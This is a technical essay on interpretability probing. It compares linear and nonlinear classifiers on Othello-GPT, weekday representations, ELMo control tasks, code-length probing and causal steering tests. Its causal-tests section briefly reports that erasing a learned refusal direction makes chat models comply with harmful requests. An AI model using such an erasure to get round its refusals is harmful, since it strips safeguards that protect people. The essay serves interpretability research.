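In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 64 squares, and a move can change the colour of stones already on the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the list of moves, not the board, and it learned to predict a legal next move with an error rate of 0.01%. Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty.

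The linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time at every layer, while the best nonlinear probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. On an untrained transformer, the lowest error rates were 26.7% for the linear probes and 25.4% for the nonlinear ones, so the nonlinear probe's accuracy didn't come simply from computing the board from the moves. Li and colleagues also edited the activations until the nonlinear probe's output matched a different board. The transformer's predictions then changed to fit the new board, with an average of 0.12 wrong moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was nonlinear in an essential way.

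A linear description of Othello-GPT's board representation turned out to work better, even though the case for a nonlinear encoding was much stronger than it is for most gaps between linear and nonlinear classifiers. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda noticed neurons that responded to one pattern of colours on odd moves and to the reverse pattern on even moves. The transformer predicts moves for both players, so he tried labelling each stone by whether it belonged to the player about to move.

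Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested this on the same transformer. The table gives error rates at each probe's best layer:

| Labels | Probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Neural network | 1.7% | 1.3% |
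| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | Not tested | 0.4% |

With the new labels, the linear probe did better than the neural network had done with the old ones. The two sets of labels differ only by whose turn it is:

| Player to move | Stone | New label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | Black | Mine |
| Black | White | Yours |
| White | Black | Yours |
| White | White | Mine |

"Mine" is the XOR of "the stone is black" and "white is to move", and "the stone is black" is the XOR of "mine" and "white is to move". No weighted sum of either pair gives its XOR.

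The two linear probes were probably doing little more than finding the empty squares. About 47% of squares have a stone on them, so a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colour of every stone would be wrong 23.5% of the time. The linear probes were wrong 20.4% and 25.0% of the time.

Nanda also trained linear probes for black and white on odd and even moves separately. Each was nearly perfect, and their directions were almost exact opposites, so they cancel when the training data includes both kinds of move. He suspects that the nonlinear probe read "this stone is mine" and "I am playing white" from the activations and computed the XOR itself.

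Simple steering supports the linear description. When Nanda and colleagues added the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations, the average number of wrong moves fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with Li and colleagues' more elaborate edits. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found linear board representations in Othello transformers, and changed the predicted moves by editing those representations at certain layers.

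### When a new label is a fair one

If researchers may change the labels whenever they find a gap between linear and nonlinear classifiers, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the linear representation hypothesis. Nanda and colleagues raise a version of this problem with an example from physics. Suppose a network that computes gravity has a neuron whose activation equals the squared distance between two objects. The neuron encodes distance nonlinearly, but it linearly encodes squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's formula.

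In Othello, there are two good reasons to prefer the new label. People can define "mine" without looking at the activations. The rules for a legal move are also the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours", so a network that predicts moves for both sides can use one procedure instead of two.

The puzzle's "country" feature provides a contrast. Among texts that mention a food, those that also mention a country lie further down the food direction than those that don't, while among texts that mention no food, those that mention a country lie further up. Reversing the projection according to whether the text mentions a food, much as one would reverse the Othello probe on alternate moves, raised the linear accuracy for "country" from 0.43 to 0.93. A linear probe might well be able to read the label "mentions a country or a food, but not both". But the network's task did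 not require that label, whereas it did require predicting "country". Calling the encoding linear because a probe can read the other label would leave the hypothesis without content.

Both cases suggest an easy check for a researcher who finds a gap between linear and nonlinear classifiers. She splits her data by another label, such as whose turn it is, and trains a separate linear probe on each part. If both probes do well and their directions are roughly opposite, the gap comes from an XOR with that label. She then has to decide whether the combined label is a concept in its own right.

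### XORs that a linear probe can read

An XOR label doesn't always produce a gap between linear and nonlinear classifiers. One experiment on LLaMA-2-13B used 1,500 statements about where cities are and 1,500 negations of them, half beginning with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". A linear probe on the activations at the final full stop classified the texts almost perfectly by whether they began with "Alice:" or were negated, but not both. The same held for other pairs of features in these experiments, including pairs whose XOR seems useless for predicting text.

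As with the four animals in Crabbé and van der Schaar's example, this is possible because the four groups of texts need not lie in a plane. If *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, then

*a* XOR *b* = *a* + *b* − 2(*a* AND *b*)

If a layer has one direction for *a*, one for *b* and one for "both", a linear classifier can also read their XOR. A model might well have a "both" direction for the basketball player Michael Jordan, in addition to directions for "Michael" and "Jordan".

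It is harder to explain why a model would have a separate direction for "from Alice and negated". Perhaps a large network mixes its features in so many nonlinear ways that some direction matches almost any combination. The results on a copy of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights are evidence against this, although training might produce richer mixtures than shuffling does. Interference could also be the cause. If two features depend on some of the same attention heads, the model may compute each one slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe can detect a small difference if it is consistent. Early layers may also compute many combinations because they lack the information to select only the ones later layers will need. The experiments don't settle which explanation is right.

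The effect was weaker in a different model, where linear probes were over 90% accurate on a name and on the sentiment of a product review, but at most 75% accurate on the XOR of the two. A probe can reach 75% by computing "*a* or *b*" instead, which matches "*a* XOR *b*" in three of the four cases. To make every XOR of *n* features linearly readable, including XORs of three or more features, a layer needs at least about 2^(*n*/2) dimensions, so a layer with 5,120 dimensions can do this for at most 24 features.

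Readable XORs can also make linear probes fail on new data. Suppose the activations are (*a*, *b*, *kab*), where *a* and *b* are now 1 or −1. The product *ab* is then their XOR, and *k* is the strength of the XOR direction. If *b* is −1 in all the training data, the third coordinate is always −*ka*, and a difference-of-means probe for *a* has weights proportional to (1, 0, −*k*). On new data where *b* is 1, the probe's score is (1 − *k*²)*a*. It still works if *k* is below 1, but its score is always 0 if *k* is 1, and it gives the wrong answer if *k* is above 1.

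In practice the XOR directions seem weak. In the city statements, negation dominated the first principal component and the name dominated the third, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth onwards. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, but transfer from plain statements to negated ones was worse.

Given these results, a researcher who tests an RBF SVM on planted labels should first check that a linear probe fails on them. If she labels texts by the XOR of two real features, for example, a linear probe may be able to predict the label, and the SVM's success would then not show that it can find nonlinear structure.

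### Seven days on a circle

Linear and nonlinear probes can also perform equally well on an encoding that no single direction describes, such as weekdays arranged in a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports this circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, with the days in calendar order. If the days are evenly spaced, a probe whose weights point towards Tuesday gives a score of 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and less for every other day. A threshold of 0.8 separates Tuesday from the other days perfectly, so a nonlinear probe can't do better.

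Other labels on the same circle would produce a gap between linear and nonlinear classifiers. A straight line can separate only days that are next to each other, so no line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. By Cover's formula, a line can reproduce 44 of the 128 possible ways to assign the seven days to two classes. This limit applies only if the days differ solely in their position in the plane. If they also differed slightly in four more dimensions, a flat boundary could reproduce all 128, and the gap could disappear.

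Numbering the days from 1 to 7 and predicting the number would reveal the curve more reliably. Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but six apart as numbers, so the best linear prediction from the two coordinates explains only about 66% of the variance, while a nonlinear method could explain all of it. As in Othello, the size of the gap between linear and nonlinear probes depends on what the researcher trains them to predict.

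Engels and colleagues test the shape of the representation directly, which avoids having to choose a label. They call a two-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift turns it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude, for example, might be independent parts. No rotation and shift can separate a circle this way, because knowing one coordinate always narrows the other down to two values. They also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to add days and months. Like Yao and colleagues, they still consider such features linear in a broader sense.

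The circle may be less of a continuous curve than it appears. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether positions between the days are meaningful to a model, mainly using Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved an early-layer activation steadily around the circle, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and rapidly in between.

Engels and colleagues reported that the circle represents time continuously, with early hours shifting a day towards the previous one. Gupta and colleagues found shifts in the same directions, but clock times shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Moving an activation along the circle hardly changed the hour that the model predicted, and activations from ordinary web text clustered around the seven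 days instead of filling the gaps. The tie between the probes may therefore be less misleading for weekdays than it first appears, because seven separate states in a plane are closer to seven directions than to a continuous curve. Their order around the circle still matters for arithmetic, though.

### Storing a sequence by magnitude

A network can also encode several things along the same directions at different scales. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one item at a time and keep their memory of it in a single vector, to memorize and reproduce a sequence of tokens. The smallest networks, with 48 and 64 activations, learned to mark each token's position by magnitude instead of direction. The positions form layers like those of an onion, and any direction through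 the space crosses several layers.

A simplified example with one activation shows what the probes would find. Suppose two tokens *x*₁ and *x*₂ are each 1 or −1, and the network stores 2*x*₁ + *x*₂:

| Activation | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First token | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second token | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

A linear probe decodes the first token perfectly, but its AUC for the second is only 0.75. A nonlinear probe could decode both, so the comparison would correctly show a gap for the second token. A quadratic fit would not fully explain the gap, because the second token's label changes three times along the line and a quadratic score can change sign only twice. With more tokens, the label for the finest layer alternates faster. The first version of TabPFN failed to fit this kind of pattern, so the nonlinear probe might also fail to detect the code.

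The GRU result is a counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis, and the network learned its nonlinear encoding without anyone designing it. But the result depended on the network's size. On the same task, networks with 128, 512 and 1,024 activations learned to store each position's token in its own linear subspace.

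## Whether the classifier reads the concept or computes it

In Othello, the nonlinear probe for black and white stones probably computed each stone's colour from two other facts that the network encoded linearly. Any nonlinear probe can compute a concept from other features in this way. So when a nonlinear probe outperforms a linear one, this shows that the activations contain enough information to compute the concept, but the network itself may never have computed it.

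Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits, encodes each along its own direction in an early layer, and multiplies them in a later layer. A researcher trains probes on the early layer to predict whether the product is above 20. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can multiply the digits itself and predict the label almost perfectly. A linear probe does worse because it can only take a weighted sum of the digits, and no weighted sum puts both 5 × 5 and 6 × 6 above a threshold and both 2 × 9 and 9 × 2 below it. This gap doesn't show that the early layer encodes the product nonlinearly, because the layer encodes only the digits.

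### Two questions about the same activations

The usual argument for linear probes is that they can compute very little themselves, so if a weighted sum of the activations predicts the concept, the network must have done most of the computation. As a probe becomes more flexible, its success depends more on what the probe can learn and less on what the network has computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, describe the extreme case, in which the activations preserve everything about the input and a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

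Hewitt and Liang also found a probe that may have computed the concept itself. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A neural network probe often labeled singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. A linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the neural network probe detected "looks plural" and "is a proper noun" separately and combined them into "plural proper noun".

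Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find. For them, the purpose of probing is to measure the mutual information between the activations *R* and the label *T*:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute *H*(*T* | *R*) directly, but a probe's expected log loss can't be lower, so subtracting that loss from *H*(*T*) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A probe with a lower log loss gives a tighter bound, however it achieved that loss. Pimentel and colleagues therefore consider the choice between "the activations encode the structure" and "the probe learned the task" a false dichotomy.

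Pimentel and colleagues point out that, under this definition, the activations of the language model BERT can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does, because BERT computes them from the sentence. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much. They therefore measure how much more information BERT's activations provide than the identity of the word being classified does alone. For parts of speech, they found an improvement in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, they found one in every language, but it was never more than 12%. They conclude that "ease of extraction" needs a formal definition, which usable information provides.

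The two sides are answering different questions. A researcher who wants to know whether a layer has kept enough information to identify glasses should use the best classifier available. If she wants to know whether the network has made that information readable by a single weighted sum, she needs a restricted classifier. If a nonlinear probe outperforms a linear one, she can't conclude that the network encodes the concept along a curve without evidence that the nonlinear probe isn't finishing a computation the network only started.

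### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang use control tasks to measure how well a probe can do by memorizing. For parts of speech, they give each distinct word a random tag, which it keeps in every sentence. "Run" might be tagged as an adjective, whether the sentence uses it as a noun or a verb. They train the same kind of probe on these tags and test it on held-out sentences. Since the random tags follow no rule, the probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and remembering its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

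| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network is only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real tags, and its much greater ability to memorize could easily explain the difference. But selectivity measures what a probe can do, and a probe that could have memorized the real tags may still have used the grammar in the activations. The linear probe also memorizes a good deal, as expected from Cover's theorem. ELMo's first layer has 1,024 activations, so if each word always produced the same activations, a flat boundary could reproduce almost any yes-or-no labeling of 1,900 words.

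The gap was larger when the task was to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. Hewitt and Liang's simplest probe for this task is bilinear, so it multiplies the activations of two words together through a learned matrix. It was 89.0% accurate, compared with 93.9% for a neural network with two hidden layers. When they chose settings that made both probes more selective, the accuracies were 91.0% and 92.8%. They conclude that some information about grammatical trees is not available to a bilinear probe. The remaining 1.8-point gap is modest support for that, especially since a neural network with one hidden layer scored 90.5% with settings chosen the same way, which is below the bilinear probe.

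A control task needs random labels that carry over from the training set to the held-out set. If every photograph had its own random label, every probe would score about 50% on held-out photographs, however much it had memorized. The researcher could instead give each person a random label, use it for all photographs of that person, and include the same people in both sets.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to language models' step-by-step reasoning. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from that reasoning into another run will recover the answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes in the main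 analysis had a higher AUC on real labels than on shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must use something besides position.

### Untrained networks

A probe can also do well on activations from a network that has learned nothing about the task. Hewitt and Liang tested this by passing ELMo's word embeddings, which don't depend on context, through an untrained network with random weights. The neural network probes in this table have one hidden layer:

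| Activations | Parts of speech, linear | Parts of speech, neural network | Grammatical links, bilinear | Grammatical links, neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 97.1% | 79.9% | 86.5% |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 97.3% | 89.7% | 92.5% |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 97.0% | 84.5% | 89.5% |

On grammatical links, the gap between the linear and nonlinear classifiers is 6.6 points for the untrained network, but only 2.8 and 5.0 points for ELMo's two layers. The gap on parts of speech is also largest for the untrained network. Training seems to have made grammar more accessible to a linear classifier. A researcher who looked only at ELMo's second layer might have taken its 5.0-point gap as evidence that ELMo had learned a nonlinear encoding of grammar. In the particle detector study, the untrained networks also accounted for most of the gap on oxygen.

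### Counting the bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a measure that includes the effort of learning the task. If one person has the activations and labels and another has only the activations, the measure is the number of bits the first must send for the second to know all the labels.

With the online version of this code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. Nobody has trained a probe before the first block, so each label in it costs log₂ *K* bits, where *K* is the number of classes. Both people then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to compress the next block. Each label in that block costs as many bits as the probe's log loss on it, so the total is

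*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(*yⱼ* | *hⱼ*)

where *t*₁ is the size of the first block, the sum runs over all later labels, and each probability comes from the probe trained on the earlier blocks.

Here is an example with invented numbers for 800 photographs, half of them with glasses:

| Photographs | Labels seen in training | Linear, bits per label | Nonlinear, bits per label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
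| 1–100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Total | | 390 bits | 430 bits |

The nonlinear probe makes better predictions by the end, but the linear probe has the shorter code because it learned faster. Which code is shorter depends on the amount of data. If the sender had 800 more photographs, and the linear probe needed 0.33 bits for each new label and the nonlinear probe 0.22, the totals would be 654 and 606 bits, and the nonlinear probe would have the shorter code. A researcher should therefore report the code length for each block as well as the total.

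Voita and Titov compared part-of-speech tags with random tags by the length of the code needed to send them, using a neural network probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, the probe was 97.5% accurate on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones, but the real tags took only 96 kilobits to send and the random ones 515. On the embedding layer, where a word has the same vector in every sentence, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real tags still took fewer kilobits (173 against 302). Changing the probe's size or depth could change which tags it predicted more accurately, but the code for the real tags was shorter in all ten settings they tried.

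They also used a code that sends the probe's weights along with the labels and removes hidden units that add more to the code's length than they save. Each probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On the model's first layer, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 of these units, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260.

Code length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. When Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the embedding layer with random ones, accuracy at tagging parts of speech fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. For labeling phrases, the code grew from 570 to 1,081 kilobits, close to the 1,149 needed with the embeddings alone.

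### Applying the controls to an RBF SVM and TabPFN

These studies used linear probes and neural networks. Control tasks also work with an RBF SVM without changes, but the result will depend on γ. With a large γ, the SVM relies mostly on a photograph's nearest neighbours, so it will do well even when each person is given a random label, if photographs of the same person have similar activations. With a very small γ, it is almost linear, and its selectivity should be close to a linear probe's. Choosing γ to maximize selectivity would push the SVM towards a flat boundary and shrink its accuracy advantage over the linear probe, whatever the network encodes. If the researcher wants the SVM to estimate the best possible accuracy, she should tune it on the real labels and report its selectivity separately.

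TabPFN has no weights fitted to the task, so she can't make it more selective with a penalty or a smaller hidden layer. It compares new rows with labeled ones, which also works well on a control task, so a high score there might mean only that photographs of the same person resemble each other. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar problem with a method that prompts a language model for the label instead of training a classifier on its activations. The method scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels rule out help from the activations. If the activations identify each word, they already contain most of what a control task requires.

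The online code suits TabPFN because the researcher only has to add each block of labels to the context. But the code's length doesn't include TabPFN's own weights, which the sender and receiver must both have beforehand. TabPFNv2 predicted ten-column parity from 127 rows, so the code for such labels could be short even if the network being probed had never computed the parity. A short code would then show that the pattern is easy for TabPFN, which has seen many synthetic tables, but not that it is easy for the network's next layer. An RBF SVM doesn't have this problem, but it needs an extra step to turn its scores into probabilities. The code that sends a probe's weights can't be used with TabPFN, because fitting TabPFN produces no new weights.

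An untrained network is the easiest control to use with both classifiers. The researcher runs the same photographs through a copy of the image model with random weights and repeats the comparison, including tuning the SVM. If TabPFN beats the linear probe by as much on the random copy as on the trained model, the gap is not evidence that training produced a nonlinear encoding.

### Perfect linear accuracy with the wrong explanation

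Linear probes compute less than nonlinear ones, but they can still predict a label for reasons unrelated to the concept. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to identify the type of reasoning a question requires. They used 250 questions from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for inference to the best explanation. At layer 32 of Qwen3-14B, the probe had a cross-validated accuracy of 100%.

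Every question from a benchmark has the same label, so a probe that recognizes the benchmark is always right. The benchmarks differ in vocabulary, subject and format, and αNLI has two answer choices per question, while the others have four. A nonlinear probe couldn't beat 100% accuracy, so comparing it with a linear probe would have indicated a perfectly linear encoding of reasoning type.

Sahoo and colleagues then removed everything in the activations that they could predict linearly from the benchmark, the number of answer choices and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to chance, and they concluded that format explained the whole result. But the benchmark and the label are the same variable, so removing one removes every linear trace of the other. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did encode reasoning types. Their data therefore can't distinguish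 between a model that encodes reasoning types and one that encodes only format. They acknowledge that the method may remove genuine signal. A better test would be to label different types of reasoning within a single benchmark, which they propose as future work.

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) caught a similar problem before probing. All his harmful training prompts ended in a full stop and almost none of his harmless ones did, so a classifier given only the final punctuation had an AUC above 0.99. He removed the punctuation and then found directions that detected harmful prompts with an average AUC of 0.98 across 12 small language models.

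However, the direction depended on how he reduced a prompt to one vector. On four chat models, he compared max-pooling, which takes each activation's largest value over the prompt's tokens, with using only the last token. The two directions were 73 degrees apart on average, although each had an average AUC of 0.99 on its own kind of vector. When he removed the last-token direction from the activations and fitted new probes, the AUC fell by between 0.19 and 0.40 on last-token vectors but changed by at most 0.02 on max-pooled vectors.

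The 73-degree angle between the probes' directions corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero, so the probes' directions are related but far from the same. Part of the difference may come from the pooling, because the largest value of each activation can come from a different token, and the resulting vector may be one the model never computed. Either way, the direction a researcher reports as "the harm direction" from one of these probes depends on how she pooled the activations.

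Classifiers with near-perfect AUCs can also differ in ways that matter in practice. Across the 12 models, two ways of fitting a direction had average AUCs of 0.982 and 0.975. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the first caught 80% of harmful prompts and the second caught 71%. A linear and a nonlinear probe with the same AUC could differ by as much at a strict threshold.

### Causal tests

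Researchers can test whether a network uses a direction by erasing it or steering along it. If *v* is a direction of length 1, erasing it means replacing the activation *h* with *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*, and steering along it means replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*. Since any large enough change to *h* changes the output somehow, they should also steer along random directions of length 1 with the same α for comparison.

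Arditi and colleagues found a direction that passes this kind of test. Removing it makes chat models comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes them refuse harmless ones. They calculated it as a difference of means at the last token, as Llorente-Saguer did for one of his two directions. His other kind of probe still detected harmful prompts in models with Arditi's direction removed, with AUCs within 0.003 of those for the original chat models. A direction that detects harm well may therefore have little to do with whether the model refuses.

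Sahoo and colleagues tried to improve Qwen3's answers by moving its activations from one reasoning type towards another. The model then correctly answered 40.0% of the questions it had previously failed, compared with 31.7% when its activations were moved in random directions. The difference was not significant (p = 0.286), but the test, with 20 random directions and at most 15 questions, was too small to rule out a real effect.

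Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, also looked at what produces a probe's score. They approximated parts of Gemma-2-2B with sparse features and traced which features contributed to the score of a linear probe and which to the model's next token. They then removed the features that appeared in only one of the two traces:

| Concept | Features removed | Average probe score | Next tokens changed |
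| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | None | 102.5 | 0% |
| Toxicity | Probe only | 41.3 | 0% |
| Toxicity | Next token only | 101.8 | 100% |
| Truthfulness | None | 41.9 | 0% |
| Truthfulness | Probe only | 29.8 | 25% |
| Truthfulness | Next token only | 41.8 | 100% |

The toxicity score therefore depends on computations inside the model that hardly affect its next token. This separation is partly due to the design, because Palit and colleagues selected features that contributed to only one of the two targets. The experiment can't show that the toxicity direction is unused, since that direction might affect later tokens. On Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe-only features left the truthfulness score almost unchanged, so the method doesn't always find what a probe's score depends on.

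A nonlinear probe has no single vector to add or erase, but researchers can follow the gradient of its score, as Li and colleagues did to edit Othello boards. A small edit could change a flexible probe's prediction without changing anything the network uses, so the edit is convincing only if the network's output changes in the expected way. With an RBF SVM, the gradient also nearly vanishes far from the support vectors.

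### The nonlinear representation dilemma

Even a successful causal test can mean little if the researcher may use any nonlinear map to describe the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues this about causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher looks for a map from the activations to the algorithm's variables. She then replaces the value of one variable with its value on a second input, converts the result back into activations, and checks whether the network's output matches the algorithm's after the same replacement. The share of outputs that match is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

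A researcher may want to know whether the early layer of the network that multiplies two digits already contains the product. A flexible enough map could recognize the digits 5 and 5, multiply them and present 25 as a variable. If she replaces 25 with 6, the map could convert 6 back into the activations for 2 and 3, and the rest of the network would then output 6. The test would succeed even though the early layer encodes only the digits, because the map did the multiplication.

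The paper argues that causal abstraction becomes vacuous when there are no limits on the map, because a network can then match almost any algorithm. In its experiments, nonlinear maps achieved an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% on randomly initialized models. An accuracy of 85% from a nonlinear map on a trained network would therefore mean little until the researcher had fitted the same kind of map to an untrained copy. Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem but assumes the linear representation hypothesis. A linear map would correctly fail on the early layer of the digit network, but it could also fail on a network that really uses a nonlinear encoding, such as the one for "country" in BlueDot's puzzle.
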